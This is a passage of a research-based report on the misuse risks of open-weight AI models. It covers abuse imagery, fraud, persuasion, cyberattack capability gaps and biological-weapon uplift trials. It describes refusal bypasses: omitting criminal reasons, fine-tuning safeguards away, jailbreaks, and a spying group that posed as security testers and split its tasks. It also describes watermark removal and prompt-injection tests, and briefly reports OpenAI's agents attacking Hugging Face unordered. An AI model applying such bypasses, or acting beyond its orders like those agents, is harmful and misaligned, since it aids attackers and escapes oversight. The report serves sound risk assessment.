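The Foundation assessed 40% more still images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, as newspapers reported in October 2026, but 2025 was a low year for still images. The six-month figure is still below the total for 2024, though if the second half of 2026 matches the first, the full-year total will be about 80% above 2024's. The fall in 2025 may reflect offenders moving from pictures to videos, a shift the Foundation's analysts say they have seen.

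The analysts also saw several open-weight video models appear in 2025 and immediately become popular with offenders. The Foundation writes that these models "may also have contributed" to the rise in videos. It does not record which model produced an image, so its figures cannot show how much of the increase came from open-weight models. The totals also depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. Discovering a single forum could add many videos to the count, although the analysts' accounts of rapidly improving videos make a real increase very likely.

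AI-generated material remains a small share of confirmed reports of child sexual abuse imagery, though one report can contain many images. The Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 312,030 reports in 2025, and 491 of them (less than 0.2%) contained realistic AI-generated material, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026). The AI-generated videos were unusually severe, with 65% in the most serious category under UK law, according to the Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

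### Abuse through hosted services

Hosted services can cause the same harm when their safeguards are poor. In January 2026, X restricted its chatbot Grok after reports that it could be used to sexualise images of women and children. The Independent reports that X promised to stop Grok editing pictures of people in revealing clothes, and to block users from generating such images of real people in countries where that is illegal. Ofcom, the British regulator, continued its investigation.

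Keeping the model on a company's servers had not prevented the abuse, because X had allowed it. But X could then change the rules for every user at once, which the developers of Stable Diffusion and Flux cannot do.

It is often unclear whether an abuser has used an open-weight or a closed model. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation found companion websites that offered sexual conversations with simulated child characters and could generate criminal images during the chat. Members of the public had reached some of them through advertisements on mainstream social media. "Nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs, became able to make sexual videos too. Users see only a hosted service, but evidence that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed suggests that the operators may be running open-weight models. Releasing a model's weights can therefore help people make abusive images even if they know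 nothing about model weights.

Children's own reports also don't reliably show which tool was used to make a fake image. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves off the internet, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that these include images altered with ordinary editing software.

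### Why private copies escape watermarks

A provider can mark everything its hosted model produces. It can attach a signed record of origin to each file, or add a watermark, a pattern that people do not notice but software can find. To watermark text, the software that chooses each word can secretly divide the vocabulary into two halves and favour one of them. A 200-word passage without the watermark would usually contain between about 93 and 107 words from the favoured half, and would be very unlikely to contain 150.

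In this method, the software makes the choice after the weights produce their output, so someone with a private copy can skip that step. Developers can try to train a watermark into the weights instead, but Tse and colleagues point out that users can remove it by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing how it runs. They consider this a direct contribution to malicious use because it makes it harder for platforms and fact-checkers to recognise fakes or trace who made them.

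A watermark is fairly good evidence that a picture is AI-generated, though skilled attackers can sometimes fool the software that detects it. The lack of a watermark is very weak evidence that a picture is real, since a forger may have used a private copy of a model that doesn't add one. Labeling AI-generated pictures could even help forgers if people learn to trust any picture without a label.

Detectors that look for visual or acoustic flaws do not need the forger's cooperation, but they are unreliable. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which such detectors performed about 50% worse on real-world fakes than on the usual test sets. Even a good detector makes many mistakes when fakes are rare. Suppose a website receives a million pictures a day, 1% of them fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine pictures. It flags 9,000 fakes and 49,500 genuine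 pictures, so only about 15% of the flagged pictures are fake. These flags could help moderators decide what to examine first, but they would be a poor reason to delete pictures automatically.

Warning people doesn't work very well either. In another study that Bengio and colleagues cite, labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that participants identified from 10.7% to 21.6%.

Identifying AI-generated child abuse images can help the police, although it does not remove the harm. Some offenders claim that genuine recordings of their crimes are AI-generated, which the Internet Watch Foundation calls the "deepfake defence". The Foundation's analysts often recognise synthetic images only because they know the real victims shown in them. In those cases, detection depends more on records of past abuse than on flaws in the image.

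### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

A fraudster who wants to impersonate a finance director needs a recording of her voice, an AI model that can imitate it, an employee who can make payments and a bank account to receive the money. The model is used only to imitate the voice, and the rest of the scheme is ordinary fraud. Bengio and colleagues report cases in which executives transferred millions to impostors, and others in which people sent smaller sums because they thought they were helping a relative.

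In one experiment, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Fakes that combine video, sound and text appear easier to spot than those that use only sound or text, so a fraudster may be less likely to be detected on a phone call than in a video meeting.

Closed models can already do much of the writing for fraud. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a fraudulent email that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, wrote for researchers from an AI-generated profile of the target. The email invites an academic to join a research project and asks her to follow a link. Such an email looks innocent, so a provider could hardly refuse to write it.

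Open weights could still help a fraudster keep going, because no provider can close his account or give its records to the police. Nobody knows how many frauds this adds. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data even on how common AI-enabled fraud is, so any estimate of open-weight models' share would be a guess.

### Persuasion and influence campaigns

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how strongly they agree with a statement before and after they read a text or talk to a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 8,221 people in which AI-written propaganda increased agreement by 21.2 percentage points and real covert propaganda by 23. In a study of policy issues with 25,982 people, AI increased agreement by 9 points and human writers by 8. Talking to an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points among 2,190 people, and the change was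 still present two months later.

Real campaigns appear to have been less successful than experiments. People working for political causes have tried to use AI to change opinions, but AI providers that investigated such operations found little evidence that the public shared the content widely. Bengio and colleagues explain that getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. Voters can also scroll past a post and see others that contradict it, unlike participants in an experiment, who read what the researchers give them. This evidence predates December 2025, and newer models may be more persuasive.

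An influence campaign does not need the best model. In a study of 17 models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training made a model about 1.8 points more persuasive. On this trend, if a leading closed model shifts opinions by 12 points, an open-weight model trained with a tenth of the computing power would shift them by about 10. Hosted services and older open-weight models are probably already good enough for most propagandists, so one more open-weight release should add little to what they can do.

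Fine-tuning may be an exception. Studies have found that training a model on whether it convinced its readers makes it more persuasive, and a propagandist with the weights can do this without a provider noticing. AI companies' reports on influence campaigns would not include his campaign either, because they cover only hosted services. Social media companies can still look for the accounts that spread his posts, because he has to publish them where voters will see them.

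## Malicious use: cyberattacks

A slightly better model helps a propagandist little but can help a hacker a lot, because it may find a way into a system that its predecessor could not. How publishing weights affects cyberattacks therefore depends on how close open-weight models are to the best closed ones, and on whether attackers or defenders make better use of the open-weight models.

### How the same skill serves attackers and defenders

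A gang that wants to extort money from a hospital first gathers information about the hospital's staff and computers. It then gets in by tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw, moves through the network until it reaches patient records, copies them and demands payment. An AI model can help at each stage by drafting the deceptive email, searching code for flaws, writing an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) and sorting thousands of stolen files. An AI agent may carry out several stages in a row with little human help.

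A software company checking its own product looks for the same flaws that attackers do. Even writing an exploit can be defensive, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is serious and lets engineers test the repair. The repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not yet installed the update.

In ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, a model receives a flawed version of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, together with the repair, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. A security engineer might request the same work for good reasons, so training a model to refuse all such requests would also turn away defenders.

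### Four to seven months behind

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and closed models have always outperformed open-weight ones. Its first estimate of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), compares two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones.

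AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as breaking a cipher or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person who knows little about security, 25 for someone with one to three years' security experience, 19 for someone with three to ten years and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

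AISI then tested whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking.

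The estimate of four to seven months comes from these two kinds of test. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI found a gap of six to ten months. AISI considers the evidence from the ranges weaker because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

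Long attacks are hard partly because errors accumulate. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and could not retry, it would finish the attack 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. Real agents can retry, but the calculation illustrates how a small improvement in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing a long attack.

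The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reached a similar estimate by another method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) treats models like pupils who have sat different exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

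If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI rescales the results so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. The method lets CAISI compare models that have taken different tests, but it assumes that a single number can describe a model's skill at every kind of hacking.

On this scale, GLM-5.2 was similar in cyber skills to Opus 4.6, which is four months older, but closer in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which is six months older. Judging GLM-5.2 by its overall lag would therefore have understated its usefulness to a hacker. The difference may be larger for V4-Pro. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put the model about eight months behind overall. AISI's five-month figure for the same model covers only narrow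 cyber tasks.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also puts GLM-5.2 in the same range as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but finds it less reliable. The model solved none of a set of multi-stage attack challenges, although it often completed the early stages.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
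| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined cyber score | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

AISI probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its setup to get the best out of them. The ranges, however, overstate how well models would do in real attacks, because they have no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The estimate also describes only past progress. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that its results did not predict when open-weight models would match them.

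Price also matters to an attacker. At advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A criminal could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs help only with attacks that V4-Pro sometimes completes, and on a real network each failure might alert the victim.

### The first complete attacks

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 went further within weeks. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its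 own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 was also much weaker at the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. It built none for the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the best models built an average of 20.

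In August 2026, Z.ai announced that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would delay publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model for Z.ai during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and that this restriction has no end date. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Z.ai's announcement by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills are near the best.

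Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3 after its release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits on its own, an ability the researchers had first seen in Mythos Preview about five months earlier. They do not claim that the two models are equally good, and in October Epoch AI still estimated the gap on cyber tasks at six to seven months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in describing open-weight rivals as dangerous. But Fasano and colleagues note that in September CAISI, which doesn't sell models, rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

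GLM-5.3 is also much easier to run than Kimi K3. Its 320 billion weights, at one byte each, would fill the memory of four 80-gigabyte chips, compared with 35 for Kimi K3. Running it takes some extra memory, but a criminal group could rent enough chips. The number of chips needed to run the best open-weight hacking model therefore fell sharply in about a month.

### Refusals depend on the wording

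GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks. SaferAI tested it on Z.ai's hosted service, where Z.ai could have added filters, so the result is evidence of how little Z.ai chose to block, not of what happens to safeguards after someone downloads the weights. The Next Web reports that SaferAI also found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks.

CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and got a more mixed result. It wrote 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. Publicly known tricks for getting past refusals did not help much, and often made its answers less detailed. Yet when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks with no stated criminal purpose, GLM-5.2 never refused in up to 300 messages per task. The two evaluations are compatible if the model had learned mainly to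 refuse requests with openly criminal language, in which case a hacker could avoid refusals by leaving out his reasons.

CAISI tested the model with its built-in safeguards intact and calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, since a person with the weights can also train it to stop refusing. An attacker may hardly need to do that with GLM-5.3, because simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

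To find out what the closed models could do at their best, AISI and CAISI tested them with hosted safeguards switched off where they could. A criminal who signs up for a closed model gets the version with safeguards, so an open-weight model that is four months behind but never refuses may be more useful to him than the leading closed model.

### Attacks that people have carried out

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers told Claude they worked for a security company running legitimate tests, and they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude's reports sometimes included passwords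 that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

Attackers have used open-weight models too. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described a malicious program called LAMEHUG that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to generate commands for collecting files from infected computers. CERT-UA linked the program, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. The model helped only modestly, since a competent programmer could have written the commands in advance. The program sent its requests to a copy of the model on Hugging Face's service, so the host could have cut off its access.

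Another widely reported case turned out to be a university experiment. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) to use AI. The program, which ESET called PromptLock, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose weights had been public for three weeks. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had written the program and uploaded it to a site where security companies share suspicious files. PromptLock shows that a small open-weight model can write parts of an attack during the attack, but it had no victims and is not evidence that criminals were doing this.

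OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone ordering it, so that incident is not malicious use. Among the attacks that people did direct, the Claude campaigns are much larger than the others, but this may partly reflect differences in monitoring. Anthropic found the spying campaign because it could see the attackers' requests. It banned their accounts, warned the targets and told the authorities.

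If the same group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, some victims might still have noticed intruders on their networks. CERT-UA, for example, learned about LAMEHUG from malicious emails and the program attached to them, without access to the attackers' accounts. But a victim's records would probably not have shown that an AI system carried out most of the attack, or that the same group was attacking about 30 organisations at once. Investigators would have had to connect the victims one by one, and the attackers could have continued without finding a new provider.

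### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers have an advantage because they need only one way in. Suppose a hospital has 200 computers, each with an independent 1% chance of missing an important update. The probability that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Even if the hospital cuts the chance to 0.1% per computer, the probability is still about 18%. A model that can check many targets with little effort makes an attacker more likely to find the exposed machine. Attackers can also act on a new flaw at once, whereas the hospital has to make sure that the update doesn't break its medical equipment.

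Defenders have advantages too. They can examine their own source code and network, which an outsider usually cannot see. When a software company repairs a flaw, it protects every customer who installs the update, so one discovery can block many attacks. An attacker who gets in still has to complete a chain of steps, and defenders may stop the attack if they notice any one step. The simulated ranges do not include defenders who can do this, which is a reason to expect models to do worse against a well-run network.

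Open weights help defenders who can't send sensitive material to another company. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* mentions logs and vulnerability reports that have to stay on an organisation's own systems. A defender with a private copy also avoids refusals like those that blocked Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse the attack on their company. But the organisation itself then has to control access, monitor use and test the model. A large bank can do this more easily than a small hospital, so the defenders who gain most from open weights may be those who were already well protected.

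A defender's agent must also read emails and files written by attackers, which may contain hidden instructions meant to hijack it. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind against GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as closed American ones. A security team that chooses GLM-5.2 over a closed American model might therefore be accepting somewhat more risk in exchange for privacy.

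Defenders can get much of the benefit without open release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before attackers had anything similar. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until maintainers repair it and users install the update, so the number of flaws found overstates how much safer people became. The programme also helped only the defenders Anthropic chose. Open release makes a model available to everyone else, including volunteers who maintain widely used software, but attackers get it on the same day.

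In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, partly because attackers already had good tools. That reason is weaker now that an open-weight model can build complete exploits on its own. Their other reason, that defenders can use the new tools too, still holds, but only if defenders act quickly. Together, the tests make it likely that open release now gives moderately skilled attackers abilities they would otherwise struggle to get, but they do not show that successful attacks have become more common as a result.

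The timing of real attacks could help show whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. If AI in general favours attackers, successful break-ins should rise soon after the first closed model acquires a new skill. If open release adds to the harm, there should be a second rise four to seven months later, when open-weight models catch up. This second rise should be largest among organisations that install updates slowly, and smaller or absent among those that update within days. New models appear so often that the two rises could be hard to tell apart, but insurance claims and police records could reveal a large effect.

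Investigators could also compare how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after a patch is released with how long most users take to install the patch. If open-weight models mainly help defenders, the time users take should shrink faster than the time attackers take, and maintainers should find a growing share of serious flaws before attackers do. Seized computers would provide more direct evidence, because they can contain the model a gang used and a record of the gang's prompts.

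## Malicious use: biological and chemical weapons

A hacker can carry out a whole attack from a computer, but anyone who wants to use a biological or chemical weapon has to make it and spread it in the physical world. An AI model can therefore help with only part of the work. Researchers disagree about how large that part is. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet, so researchers can't settle the question by counting attacks.

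### The chain from knowledge to mass harm

A biological or chemical attack requires someone who intends to kill many people, information about how to do it, practical skill, materials and equipment, and a way to release the weapon.

David Manheim, who founded an organisation that studies extreme risks, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism", and the few who do seldom have both deep biological expertise and the resources to use it. The main concern with AI is that it could supply some of that expertise to a person who already has the motive. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank, raises the possibility that a chatbot might also encourage someone to cause harm.

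AI can help most by providing information. A chatbot can combine the scattered pages that a search engine returns, which a beginner may not understand, and answer follow-up questions. AISI reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Practical skill is the most disputed link. Biologists call much of it tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by doing, such as noticing that cells look unhealthy. A chatbot can suggest why an experiment failed, but only if the user notices the right things and describes them well.

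AI is less useful for obtaining materials and releasing a weapon. It can tell someone what to buy, but a supplier still has to sell it, and suppliers can check the order and the customer. In 2026, the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Spreading a weapon is a separate engineering problem. The possible scale of an attack also depends on the type of weapon, because a contagious disease can spread by itself after release, whereas the makers of a chemical weapon need to produce enough to reach every victim.

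A plan to make a bioweapon succeeds only if every step does, so the probabilities of the steps multiply. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera gives the example of a plan with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, which would succeed less than 1% of the time (0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%). She concludes that the chance of success stays extremely low even if AI helps with some of the steps.

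Suppose AI raises three of the seven steps from 50% to 80%. The plan's chance of success rises about fourfold, to 3.2%. Olvera is right that any one amateur will probably fail, but a government has to consider everyone who might try, and the expected number of successful attacks has also quadrupled. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody gets a second attempt. In practice, a person who is good at one laboratory task is likely to be good at the next, and can repeat a failed one, so the attacker's true odds may be higher.

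Publishing a model's weights affects only the parts of an attack that the model can help with, mainly getting information and perhaps skill. Guerra thinks safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state weapons programme, which has its own scientists. Open release should therefore add most to the risk from individuals and small groups, especially those with some training.

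### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a member of the team that ran the largest laboratory trial (METR, 2026). The team wanted to know whether a model that answered such questions so well could help a beginner do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic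 sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques. The people who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

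AI may have helped with individual tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices could complete a task using only the internet, the best estimate is that 14 could do so with AI, but any figure from about 7 to 26 is plausible. A very large improvement is therefore unlikely, but the data are compatible with a moderate improvement or a small decline.

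The trial was too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, far above what they observed. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The conditions were also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants got a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to find, and the researchers split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But participants could not study at home, ask other people for help or continue after eight weeks.

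### Why newer models might help more

Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers "that looked plausible but were wrong". A model that makes fewer mistakes should help more if wrong answers caused many of the failures, but better answers would change little if the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, investigated this by reading the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. They focused on choosing the right materials and method, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them made the correct product, which suggested that most had failed at the practical lab work. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and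 then used those. Only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate for the practical work could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is evidence that the advice has improved, but it does not show that beginners who follow it would succeed, since some of those who chose the wrong materials might have failed later anyway.

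A separate trial tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that AI improves beginners' knowledge much more than their practical skills.

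In many of these tests, the models did better alone than novices did using them. On one virology test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28% and the latest models 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times. The novices were evidently failing to get the models' best answers, so the gap could narrow as people gain experience with AI or as models learn to ask for missing details.

There appears to be no published laboratory trial with 2026 models, or with people who already have some training. Trained people may be more worrying than untrained people because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

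Both trials measured the effect of AI in general, not of open release. The laboratory trial is still relevant to open-weight models because anyone can now download a model about as capable overall as those it tested. Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5, which participants could use in the last two weeks of the trial. To measure the marginal risk of open release, researchers would need to compare novices using an open-weight model without safeguards to novices using a hosted model with safeguards.

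### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had to judge this risk before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Testing the model as released would have revealed little, because it refused questions about biological weapons and an attacker could train it to stop refusing. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to produce the most dangerous version they could. They imagined an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

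The researchers trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which reduced refusals almost to zero without making it less capable. They also trained it to do better at biology tasks while using the web. They kept the altered versions private and described their methods only in outline.

The altered model beat o3, a closed model, by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model. It was generally more capable than the open-weight models already available, but on most tests at least one of those models scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to publish. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing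 what the best models could do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model stayed below OpenAI's "high" threshold.

In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the threshold, which made o3 a useful comparison. But the month before, the company had begun to treat another product, ChatGPT Agent, as "high" in biology. Scoring below o3 therefore doesn't mean that gpt-oss-120b was far below the threshold.

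Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same harmful training. This probably made those models look weaker than they could be, and so made the release of gpt-oss seem to add more risk than it did. Other limits work in the opposite direction. The researchers used fairly little training data and simple software tools, and an attacker might prefer gpt-oss for reasons the tests didn't measure, such as being easy to run. The tests were also mostly written questions about harmless biology, and the laboratory trial showed that written tests can be poor predictors of practical success.

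The "worst case" was only the worst OpenAI could produce with the methods of August 2025. The weights will stay available, so someone can apply better training methods, data or tools to the same model years later.

Few other developers publish comparable tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation standards the paper proposes, and most met none.

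Newer open-weight models are also more capable than gpt-oss. In October 2026, Guerra said that those her team had tested were quite comparable to the leading models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and "pretty trivial". In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. An open-weight model at that level has no hosted safeguards once someone downloads it, and some open-weight models hardly refuse even unaltered, as SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2 showed. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that strong safeguards on closed models provide little practical security if equally capable open-weight models will answer the same questions.

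### Specialised biological tools

Like chatbots, biological design tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. These AI systems are trained on data such as gene and protein sequences, and scientists use them to predict how a mutation will change a virus or to design a new protein. Sandbrink (2023) distinguished the two kinds of risk in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. Language models may help more people reach an existing level of harm, while biological design tools may make worse pathogens possible.

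The tools can already design working viruses. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that genome models called Evo had designed 16 viruses that infected and killed bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Viruses of this kind do not infect people and could have medical uses. Turning a design into a weapon would still require the other steps in the process.

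RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 of the most advanced tools for their Global Risk Index. They rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and another 15 "Amber", according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The 13 Red tools are the source of the widely quoted figure that 23% of the highest-performing tools have high misuse potential. Eight of the 13 were fully open source. Bengio and colleagues explain that the rating reflected accessibility as well as dangerous capabilities, so the large share of open tools in the Red group may partly result from how the index works.

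*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that the same analysis found no correlation between a tool's dangerous capabilities and how easy it was to obtain. If developers had restricted access according to danger, the more dangerous tools would have been harder to obtain. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

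These tools have a different history of openness from chatbots because academic scientists build many of them and share them so that others can check and extend the work. Many have no hosted version with safeguards to compare them with, and some are small enough to run on modest hardware.

Until recently, the main barrier to misusing biological tools was that they are hard to use. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could already begin to operate them, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. An agent built on an open-weight model could run an open biological tool without any provider seeing how either is used. Keeping the most dangerous tools private might help less over time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members sell advanced AI, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026)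 that such AI may become able to approximate restricted tools from published papers and open software.

### Chemical weapons

There is much less public evidence on chemical weapons. La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : des terroristes pourraient développer des armes chimiques et biologiques* (2026) describes a report in which the organisation Crimson Flare warned that open models without safeguards could make some steps of chemical and biological weapons research easier. The report did not show that a novice could make a working weapon with AI alone, since making one would still require practical knowledge, equipment and specialised skills. In March 2026, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons judged that AI could speed up some chemical research and create new security problems.

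Although the argument about links in a chain also applies to chemistry, the numbers from the biology trials cannot be used there, because a person who struggles to keep cells alive might find some chemical work easier or might have more trouble getting the materials.

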